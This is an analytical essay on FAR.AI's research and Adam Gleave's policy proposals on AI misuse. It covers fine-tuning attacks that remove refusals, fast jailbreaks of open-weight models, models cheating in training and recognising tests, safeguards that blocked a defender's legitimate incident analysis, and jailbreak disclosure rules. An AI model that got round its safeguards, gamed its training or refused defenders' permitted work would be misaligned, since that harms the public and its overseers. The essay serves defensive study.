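Gleave's early examples were closed models. In March 2024, on The Cognitive Revolution's *Exploitable by Default*, he described FAR.AI's tests of OpenAI's fine-tuning service for GPT-4. The model lost much of its tendency to refuse even when the training data contained nothing harmful. Safety training teaches a model to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests, and further training in helpfulness can weaken the refusals. Gleave called this safety training "really quite fragile". A well-meaning company could therefore unknowingly give its customers an unsafe model, and checking the training data for harmful examples would not catch the problem. When FAR.AI misused the service on purpose, the model produced political misinformation, malicious code and private email addresses.

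Models released after GPT-4 had the same weakness. FAR.AI's newsletter *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025) reported that fine-tuning attacks still worked on DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1, with harmfulness scores close to 100%. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 are closed models, so keeping the weights private was not enough to protect their refusals. Because they kept the weights, however, the companies could still monitor the altered models and shut them off.

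Gleave argued in 2024 that a model can add risk even if human experts can already do what it does, because it can lower the cost. Good hackers are rare and expensive, and even a secret flaw in a phone's operating system, which sells for around $1 million, is hard to profit from. If a model can automate the work, a small group can attack on a scale that used to be uneconomical. He added that defenders get the same tools, so the long-run effect on security need not be bad.

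### The safety gap

Dombrowski and colleagues measured how much danger the refusals were hiding. They define a model's *effective dangerous capability* as its ability to give accurate, usable answers to harmful requests. The *safety gap* is the difference in this ability between the model as released and the same model without its safeguards. A direct test would need a set of dangerous questions with correct answers, which would itself be dangerous to publish, so the team used a substitute:

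$$E = \text{accuracy} \times \text{compliance}, \qquad \text{safety gap} = E_{\text{removed}} - E_{\text{released}}$$

Accuracy is the share of correct answers on a multiple-choice test of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions are harmless but cover knowledge close to the dangerous kind. Compliance is the share of openly harmful requests that the model answers, as judged by another AI model.

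The team ran these tests on Meta's Llama-3 models, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Accuracy in biology rose with model size from about 55% to about 85%. Removing the safeguards barely changed these scores, but it raised compliance with the harmful requests from under 5% for most models to as much as 95%. If compliance rose from 5% to 95% at every size, the gap would be about 0.5 for the smallest model and almost 0.8 for the largest. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 models showed a similar pattern.

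The released models' scores hardly rose with size, so a developer who tested only the released versions would conclude that a model with 400 times as many parameters is no more dangerous. In 2025 Dombrowski and colleagues found no public evidence that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their models with the safeguards removed.

The direction of the results is more reliable than the exact numbers. Guessing on a four-option test gets about 25% of the answers right, so 55% is less impressive than it looks. Models may also do worse on dangerous questions than on the harmless substitutes, which would mean the method overstates the danger. The study compared models of different sizes, not of different dates, so it doesn't show that the gap is "growing over time", as FAR.AI's newsletter puts it. None of this affects the finding that matters most for Gleave's argument, which is that the knowledge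 is still there when the refusals are gone.

### The open models of 2026

FAR.AI tries to jailbreak each leading open-weight model when it comes out. Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution in July 2026 that this had never taken his team longer than "a few hours". Jailbreaking the best closed models takes weeks. FAR.AI left the open models off the first version of its leaderboard while it worked out a fair standard for them.

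That comparison partly reflects neglect, because Gleave thinks open-weight developers could make ordinary jailbreaks harder by copying the refusal training that closed developers already use. He thinks the time and hardware needed to alter a model's weights deter some attackers, but not capable and well-funded ones. FAR.AI usually needs at least a few weeks, and a minimum number of specialized chips, to set up fine-tuning for a new open-weight model. That may overstate the deterrent, because once one group publishes an altered model, everyone else can download it.

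The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, found similar risks when they tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to NIST, the US standards agency, the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models.

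Gleave expects that if every American company adopted the best safeguards now in use, most misuse would shift to open-weight models, most of which Chinese companies develop. American companies haven't all done this yet, since FAR.AI could still break Grok and Gemini for a few hundred dollars or less. But his reasoning is sound, because an attacker has little reason to spend weeks on a closed model when an open one takes hours. Hardening closed models would still help by forcing attackers to use weaker systems, though how much depends on how far open models lag behind.

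### The case for openness

Gleave does not want to ban open weights. He said it would be "a real shame" to lose them, and his own field would suffer badly. FAR.AI's experiments with lie detectors, for example, needed access to the internal activity of Llama and Qwen models.

The Hugging Face break-in supplied a second argument. Hugging Face used an open-weight model to investigate the attack, though the show notes for Gleave's July interview attribute the investigation to OpenAI. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that its staff first sent the attack logs to leading closed models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own servers and analyzed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of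 days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving its systems.

Closed developers could solve part of this problem by giving known defenders wider access, which Gleave supports, but they could not as easily offer the privacy of running a model on one's own machines. Still, Hugging Face wrote that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advised defenders to have a capable model tested and ready on their own machines before an attack.

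The technology industry made a broader case the same month in an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). More than 270 companies and organizations had signed it by 3 August, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, but not Anthropic. Much of the letter is about the economic benefits of open weights, which it says let small firms build on advanced models, increase competition, and free customers from depending on one supplier. On safety, it argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', that a few closed models would be single points of failure, and that outsiders will find and fix weaknesses in open models, as they do in open-source software.

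The point about defenders is strong, and the Hugging Face case supports it. The comparison with open-source software is weaker. Users of a flawed program install the repaired version because they want to be safe, but a person who wants help with a weapon will keep the old version of the model. The letter also asks for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That is a reasonable rule for a product that its maker can recall, but an open-weight model will already be on thousands of computers by the time the harm is demonstrated.

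However, the letter mainly opposes prohibition, which Gleave also opposes. He differs from the letter on how much a developer should do to a model before releasing it.

### Taking the knowledge out

Gleave's favorite short-term measure is pre-training filtering, which limits what a model learns about dangerous subjects. A developer who doesn't want a model to help with anthrax can leave papers on anthrax out of the training data, and very few users will notice. Independent researchers have tested filtering, the UK AI Security Institute has sponsored work on it, and OpenAI used it for gpt-oss, its open-weight model.

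Choosing what to leave out of training data is difficult. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants*, a call for proposals from another AI company, lists this as an open problem. The effect of any single document is hard to predict, good labels require scarce experts, and a crude filter removes a lot of harmless science.

Filtering is also reversible, because someone who has the missing material can train the model on it. Gleave estimates that this would take anywhere from millions of tokens to hundreds of billions, and he thinks the higher figure is more likely. He also estimates that training a model with 120 billion parameters costs about $2 million. By the common rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter, such a run covers 2.4 trillion tokens, so a million tokens cost less than a dollar and a hundred billion cost roughly $80,000. The cost would deter nobody at the low end of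 his range, and at the high end it would stop most amateurs but not a state or a rich criminal gang.

Gleave mentions two other approaches:

- **Gradient routing** confines dangerous knowledge to one part of the model. In ordinary training, any example can change any of the parameters. Here the developer lets the dangerous examples change only a chosen section, and removes that section before release. Trusted laboratories could receive the missing part and run the whole model on their own hardware. But a leaked copy would be as hard to recall as any other download, and developers must still identify much of the dangerous material.
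- **Tamper-resistant refusal training** leaves the knowledge in place and tries to build the refusals in so deeply that removing them ruins the model. This would be very useful if it worked, since developers could add it after pre-training. So far it has a poor record. Dombrowski and colleagues cite later tests that found such safeguards "relatively brittle".

None of these measures stops someone who can train a comparable model from scratch, which Gleave thinks would cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars.

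Gleave attributes the slow adoption of filtering to the economics of training. Pre-training costs orders of magnitude more than any later stage, so developers with a working recipe are reluctant to change it. Closed developers can also rely on monitors and refusals. Gleave understands the caution but thinks it is a mistake, like neglecting a child's upbringing until the age of 12 and then trying to get the last six years right. He suggests that developers start by filtering a very small share of the data and work up from there. He expects open-weight developers to adopt filtering first because they have fewer alternatives.

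FAR.AI wants to make this easier by testing filtering at larger scales. Training a near-replica of Nvidia's small Nemotron Nano model costs it about $100,000 per run. The figure for Nemotron Super is $2 million, when trained only until more data would be an inefficient use of computing power. FAR.AI plans to publish the filters and data it considers safe and share the rest privately with developers.

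Gleave also announced a $2 million grant program for academics and independent researchers working on open-weight safety. The money would pay for about 20 of the smaller runs or one of the larger ones. According to its *Grantmaking* page, FAR.AI's existing program has $12 million from the foundation Open Philanthropy but considers only researchers nominated by experts.

### Moonshot's trimmed model

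In October 2026 Moonshot tried something similar on a model near the frontier. It removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, and published the effect. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that a version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, while the released version solved 81%. K3 had solved 33.3%. Removing the material doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but undid only about a sixth of the improvement over K3.

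This is an imperfect test of Gleave's proposal because Moonshot removed the security material late in training. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as "a post-trained version of Kimi K3", so the new model inherited whatever K3 had learned in pre-training. According to Maier (2026) in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot removed security material from mid-training, which follows the main pre-training, and from its reinforcement learning tasks. It kept the general coding tasks at both stages.

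Earlier filtering might have done more, but probably not enough. Hacking draws on the same skills as ordinary programming, and a model that can find and repair a flaw already has much of the ability it needs to exploit it. Gleave's argument needs a small correction here, since the danger also depends on what a model can work out for itself. In cybersecurity, a filter thorough enough to work would also remove much of what Hugging Face needed in July. Filtering should work better in biology, where more of the danger comes from specific facts and procedures that most users never need.

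Moonshot had the more modest aim of not extending the frontier of hacking ability with open weights. It said that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. By its own count, DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test, so an attacker who found Moonshot's trimmed model inadequate could download DeepSeek's slightly better one.

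## The safety standards and reporting rules he proposes

Moonshot voluntarily trimmed its model, but attackers could still download DeepSeek's. Gleave begins his case for outside rules with the same problem among closed models. Safeguards differ widely between companies, so an attacker refused by one model can try another. Developers with weaker safeguards could close the gap by adopting defenses their competitors already use, but some haven't, and he concludes that self-regulation doesn't work.

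In July 2026 he told WIRED that AI models are "less regulated than restaurants" and called the idea that AI companies could regulate themselves "nonsense". The restaurant comparison was a little unfair to some American states, because California and New York had passed laws that require frontier developers to publish safety reports, and an Illinois law was about to require outside audits of their safety practices. But Congress had set no specific safety requirements.

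There is some evidence that attackers use whatever models they can get. Researchers at the University of Cambridge found that members of Boko Haram, a terrorist group in Nigeria, had used AI systems from at least six companies to plan attacks. Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that the group trains its cells in jailbreaking. He added that these uses weren't very sophisticated, and that models shouldn't be expected to refuse some of them, such as help with logistics.

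Strong safeguards at two of the four companies on the leaderboard don't help much if attackers can choose the other two. Anthropic and OpenAI built theirs without a law requiring it, which could be an argument against mandatory standards, and FAR.AI itself hopes that public rankings will make companies compete on security. But a company with weak safeguards saves money and annoys fewer customers with refusals, while most of the harm from misuse falls on other people. Publicity may persuade some companies to improve anyway, but there is no reason to expect it to work on all of them.

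AI companies' safety promises also have a poor record. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* describes a July 2026 review by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety and has long campaigned for tougher action. It found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development near certain danger thresholds. A pause would cost a company far more than a better monitor, so the review is good evidence that companies back away from expensive pledges but weaker evidence about whether they keep cheaper ones.

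### The Minimal Standard as a policy tool

FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards is meant to be a rule that governments could use now. Under version 1.0, developers should deploy reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards, so that no known or easily found version of the listed attacks reliably produces working help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks.

Timm and colleagues chose a minimum because the right level of protection is hard to define. Defining it would require working out who the attackers are, what they could do with a model's help and how much risk is acceptable. The argument for a minimum is much simpler. If several competitors already run a defense in commercial products, it is evidently possible and affordable, so other developers have little excuse for not using it.

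Failing the standard is therefore much more informative than passing it. A model that fails has weaknesses that others have fixed. A model that passes may still fall to a better attack, as GPT-5.6 did when the UK AI Security Institute's experts tested it. For this reason *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* calls the standard a floor and warns that meeting it does not certify a model as secure. The announcement suggests three uses for it:

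- Governments could require it of any model that they buy.
- Testing bodies could use it to decide which models and domains need their limited time.
- Countries could use it as a common reference point when they negotiate about frontier AI.

Procurement looks like the easiest place to start, since a government can set conditions on what it buys without regulating everyone else. But this would only influence developers that want government customers. A contract would also need more exact wording than "reasonable" and "reliably", which leave a lot of room for argument. For example, the leaderboard counts a jailbreak as universal if it works on 75% of requests, but a buyer would have little reason to feel safe with a model on which one works 70% of the time.

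Publishing a minimum standard may also lead developers to do just enough to pass and neglect whatever the test leaves out. To partly address this, FAR.AI withheld some attacks and plans to raise the standard as attacks and defenses improve. The published building blocks also combine into more than 100 million valid attacks, so a developer can't pass by memorizing a few prompts. A developer that trained its safeguards on a large random sample of these combinations would be doing what the standard is meant to encourage.

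A standard based on a fixed list of attacks works for attacks of those kinds, but it doesn't stop developers from neglecting others. Safeguards are already uneven, and Gleave thinks companies introduced them for biology first partly because their voluntary commitments concentrated on it. A fixed list could likewise draw effort away from defenses against adaptive attacks.

The standard also requires only what some companies have already achieved. It covers misuse but no other dangers, and FAR.AI has yet to decide what to require of open-weight models, which are the easiest to break. If attackers do pick the weakest model, the lack of requirements for open-weight models is the most important gap.

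### Reporting jailbreaks

Any list of known attacks goes out of date, so developers also need to hear about new ones. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue that researchers often have no way to report attacks to developers safely. Rich Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS Research, an AI safety nonprofit, and has found universal jailbreaks in several model families.

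Many companies have no proper channel for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, exclude them from any programs they have for reporting security flaws. SpaceXAI directs people to an email address instead. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

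OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks that concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but only if the researcher has been accepted into the company's program and has signed a nondisclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement forbids participants to disclose a jailbreak without the company's consent, even after the weakness is fixed. OpenAI's agreement covers all prompts, findings and communications. Neither clearly allows a researcher to warn a second company whose model has the same weakness.

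The companies also judge for themselves how serious a report is, often by unpublished criteria. Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that one developer had dismissed a jailbreak that FAR.AI considered severe, while another treated the same kind of output as an emergency. Developers have reason to understate how serious a report is, because a confirmed jailbreak is embarrassing and a written record of it could later help someone sue them for negligence. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) notes that companies differ widely in whether and how they acknowledge flaws specific to AI.

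Anthropic is more open about cyber jailbreaks. Anyone can report one that affects Fable 5 without signing an agreement, tell other companies about it, and publish after coordinating the timing with Anthropic. The company set up this program after the US government cut off access to Fable 5 over an alleged cyber jailbreak, days after launch. Barton-Cooper and Gleave infer that the program is more open than the one for weapons because of outside pressure, rather than the severity of the risk. That is plausible, but stricter secrecy about biological weapons also makes some sense, because a leak about them is much harder to repair than one about software.

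Google rejects disclosure programs for jailbreaks. It says that fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts" and prefers the reporting tools inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks given a few examples. They also tried Google's tools, a thumbs-down button with a choice of labels and a form for reporting illegal content. Neither let them describe the method behind a jailbreak, and Google did not promise a response through either.

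Both sides are partly right about how long repairs take, since Gleave himself says that retraining a large model is slow but updating the monitors around it is quick. Even if Google is right that repairs take a long time, that is a reason to hear about problems early and keep them secret for longer, rather than to have no reporting channel.

The essay asks developers to do four things immediately:

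- Limit nondisclosure agreements to harmful outputs and full prompts. Researchers could describe their work in general terms after a repair or a set period, and could inform governments and other affected developers.
- Publish the criteria for a severe jailbreak in enough detail for an outside expert to apply them. Ideally, researchers could appeal to an independent expert, and the company would publish how often its leadership overruled the result.
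- Accept reports all year and for many kinds of harm, instead of running narrow contests for a month or two.
- Regularly share data on jailbreaks and repairs with one another, and say publicly how much they share. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, already has an agreement for this.

In the July interview, Labenz proposed that developers also share collections of requests a model should refuse, along with harmless ones it should answer. Gleave liked the idea and thought much of the cyber material could be public. He preferred private exchange for biology, because a list of the most dangerous questions might give someone ideas.

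### An independent clearinghouse

In the longer run, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organization between researchers and companies. Its work on each report would go roughly as follows:

1. It receives the report, at any time of year, from a person whose identity it has checked.
2. It grades the jailbreak on a common scale that all the leading companies helped to write, with outside specialists checking the dangerous outputs.
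3. It tells every affected company and the relevant government bodies at the same time. Everyone keeps the details secret for a limited period while the companies make repairs.
4. It then helps the researcher publish, with credit and a reward from a fund that the companies pay into. It also publishes figures on how common and severe jailbreaks are and how long each model's developer takes to fix them.

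The model is CERT/CC, a center at the Software Engineering Institute that has coordinated repairs to software flaws since 1988. No single company can suppress a flaw reported there. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and other universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into CERT/CC's process, though it depends on companies choosing to take part. An executive order in June directed the US Treasury and two security agencies to set up a voluntary clearinghouse with industry, according to CGTN (2026). That clearinghouse is meant to find and fix flaws in software, which is a different problem from jailbreaks.

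Figures on repair times would be especially useful, because Gleave's claim that defenders can win depends partly on how long repairs take, and his leaderboard doesn't include that.

The comparison with software has limits. A software patch usually fixes a particular vulnerability, but the attackers in FAR.AI's Go experiments kept finding variations on an attack that the defender had trained against. Even a general description of a repaired jailbreak might therefore help someone find the next one. The clearinghouse would also need strong security, because it would hold an unusually dangerous collection of working attacks. Companies that fear lawsuits may not want an outside body to record exactly when they learned of a problem.

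The essay warns that researchers may break a company's usage rules just by looking for jailbreaks, and that the usual legal protections may not cover them. Oddly, its four immediate measures don't include a promise from companies not to ban or sue people who test in good faith, and a better reporting form won't help much if researchers are afraid to use it.

### Safety margins and advance notice

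Rules about jailbreaks do little to stop a model that causes harm on its own. To prevent loss of control, Gleave wants developers to keep well away from training methods they know cause problems.

In July, Labenz suggested to Gleave that a simple lesson from recent failures was to use less *reinforcement learning*, training in which a model learns from scores for what it does. Some of this training makes models better behaved, and Gleave thought a fixed limit would be too crude because the source of the scores matters so much. The scores may come from people, from a model applying written principles, or from a program that checks only whether a task is complete.

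Gleave described a *safety margin*. A developer would start from a training recipe that seems to produce well-behaved models and find out how much more of a risky kind of training it takes before models cheat. It would set its limit some distance below that amount and check regularly whether new models had entered the margin. If they had, it would make the next limit stricter. If better methods allowed more of the risky training before models cheated, the developer could raise the limit.

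After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI found that cheating had become more frequent over a training run, which is the kind of trend a safety margin could catch. But the margin works only if problems grow gradually and developers can measure them. Gleave says models sometimes write that they know they are in a test, so a low cheating rate may just mean that a model recognized the test. *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), FAR.AI's summary of a July conference, calls for reliable measurements and enforceable standards, and describes tests that use only a fraction of the computing power models get in real use. Regulators could probably enforce a jailbreak standard well before they could enforce a safety margin.

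Gleave also wants to protect developers' ability to read what models are thinking. Future models might reason in *neuralese*, internal numbers that never become readable text, which would leave chain-of-thought monitors with nothing to read. Participants at a recent FAR.AI workshop discussed a very modest agreement under which each developer would tell the others before training such a model. The developer could still train it and wouldn't have to explain its method.

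Many developers were reluctant even to give this notice, because they saw it as a leak of intellectual property. Gleave found this discouraging, since the notice would contain only "one bit of information". But research is expensive partly because most ideas fail, so learning that a rival is betting on neuralese could be very valuable to a company deciding what to research.

Because of this resistance, Gleave suspects that a third party will have to step in, though he didn't say who that should be. The developers' objection suggests that a third party could, for example, receive such notices in confidence and check that a company has some other way to monitor the model. The company needn't reveal every secret for this check. Speakers at *AViD Workshop 2026*, an event on verifying AI development, covered techniques such as confidential computing and *zero-knowledge proofs*, which let someone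 prove a statement without revealing the information behind it.

### The United States and China

American rules alone wouldn't prevent misuse, because attackers could use Chinese open-weight models. Gleave thinks the US and Chinese governments share an obvious interest in preventing it, since neither wants terrorists to build bombs or biological weapons.

Gleave believes the United States and China could agree on broadly similar safety standards and make access to each other's markets depend on meeting them. They could also have a tacit understanding that a secret project by either side would have consequences. He considers this "pretty doable", partly because he thinks people exaggerate the race. In his view, China is mostly trying not to fall behind and copies much of what American companies do.

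He is much more skeptical of an agreement to stop until researchers make a particular advance. If the United States stopped alone, he expects China would keep going and at least catch up. He thinks a mutual pause would need far more political work than anyone has done and would be unstable. Other countries would also start to matter if it lasted more than a year.

Supporters of a pause can reply that common standards only spread practices that already work. If Irving is right about systems that are better than their supervisors, both countries could meet every standard and still build a system neither can control. Irving wants governments to slow development, and some researchers want to go further. FAR.AI's newsletter *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* reports that Aaron Scher of MIRI presented a proposal for a superintelligence treaty at a FAR.AI seminar.

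Gleave's objections are mostly about what governments will agree to, and he may well be right about that, but they don't show that shared standards would be enough. The two approaches are also partly compatible, because a pause would need inspections and some trust between governments, and shared standards could help build both. How much time there is to build them depends on when superhuman systems arrive, and Gleave and Irving disagree about that.

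Restricting market access would also do little to prevent the misuse that worries Gleave most. A government can keep a product out of shops and public contracts, but it can't easily stop people from downloading an open-weight model. And not all American companies depend on Chinese customers. Anthropic already bars users based in China, although Gleave says everyone he knows there has a Claude account.

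### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, two months after Gleave dismissed voluntary commitments, President Trump signed a voluntary accord on AI safety with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. The signatories include every company on FAR.AI's leaderboard. The accord calls for internal controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reports that it leaves room for federal legislation later. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes its terms more critically: "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

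The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. They will also announce by 31 December how they plan to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum internal standards for these controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

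This is closer to what Gleave wants than the situation in July was. Outsiders will look at the companies' work, and the planned controls address the kind of failure that led to the Hugging Face break-in. But the deadlines don't commit anyone to a common public test like the Minimal Standard or cover jailbreak reports from independent researchers. The government has also been secretive about its own plans. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), written by AI policy advocates that September, asked Trump to publish a separate voluntary framework for federal reviews of frontier models.

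FAR.AI already tests models for several leading developers, but it has no power to enforce its findings. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that the companies listen, but then dispute how severe the problems are, choose their own timetable for fixes and don't guarantee that they will act. An auditor under the accord could easily end up in the same position, with the added difficulty of criticizing the company that hired it.

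Gleave has an interest in this debate, because rules requiring outside testing would probably bring FAR.AI more influence and more work from developers and governments. FAR.AI also tests models for OpenAI, one of the two companies that did best on its leaderboard. These interests are a good reason for other groups to repeat the tests, though they don't make his arguments wrong. FAR.AI has made this easier by publishing its methods and offering the unredacted report to governments, safety institutes, developers and established security researchers.
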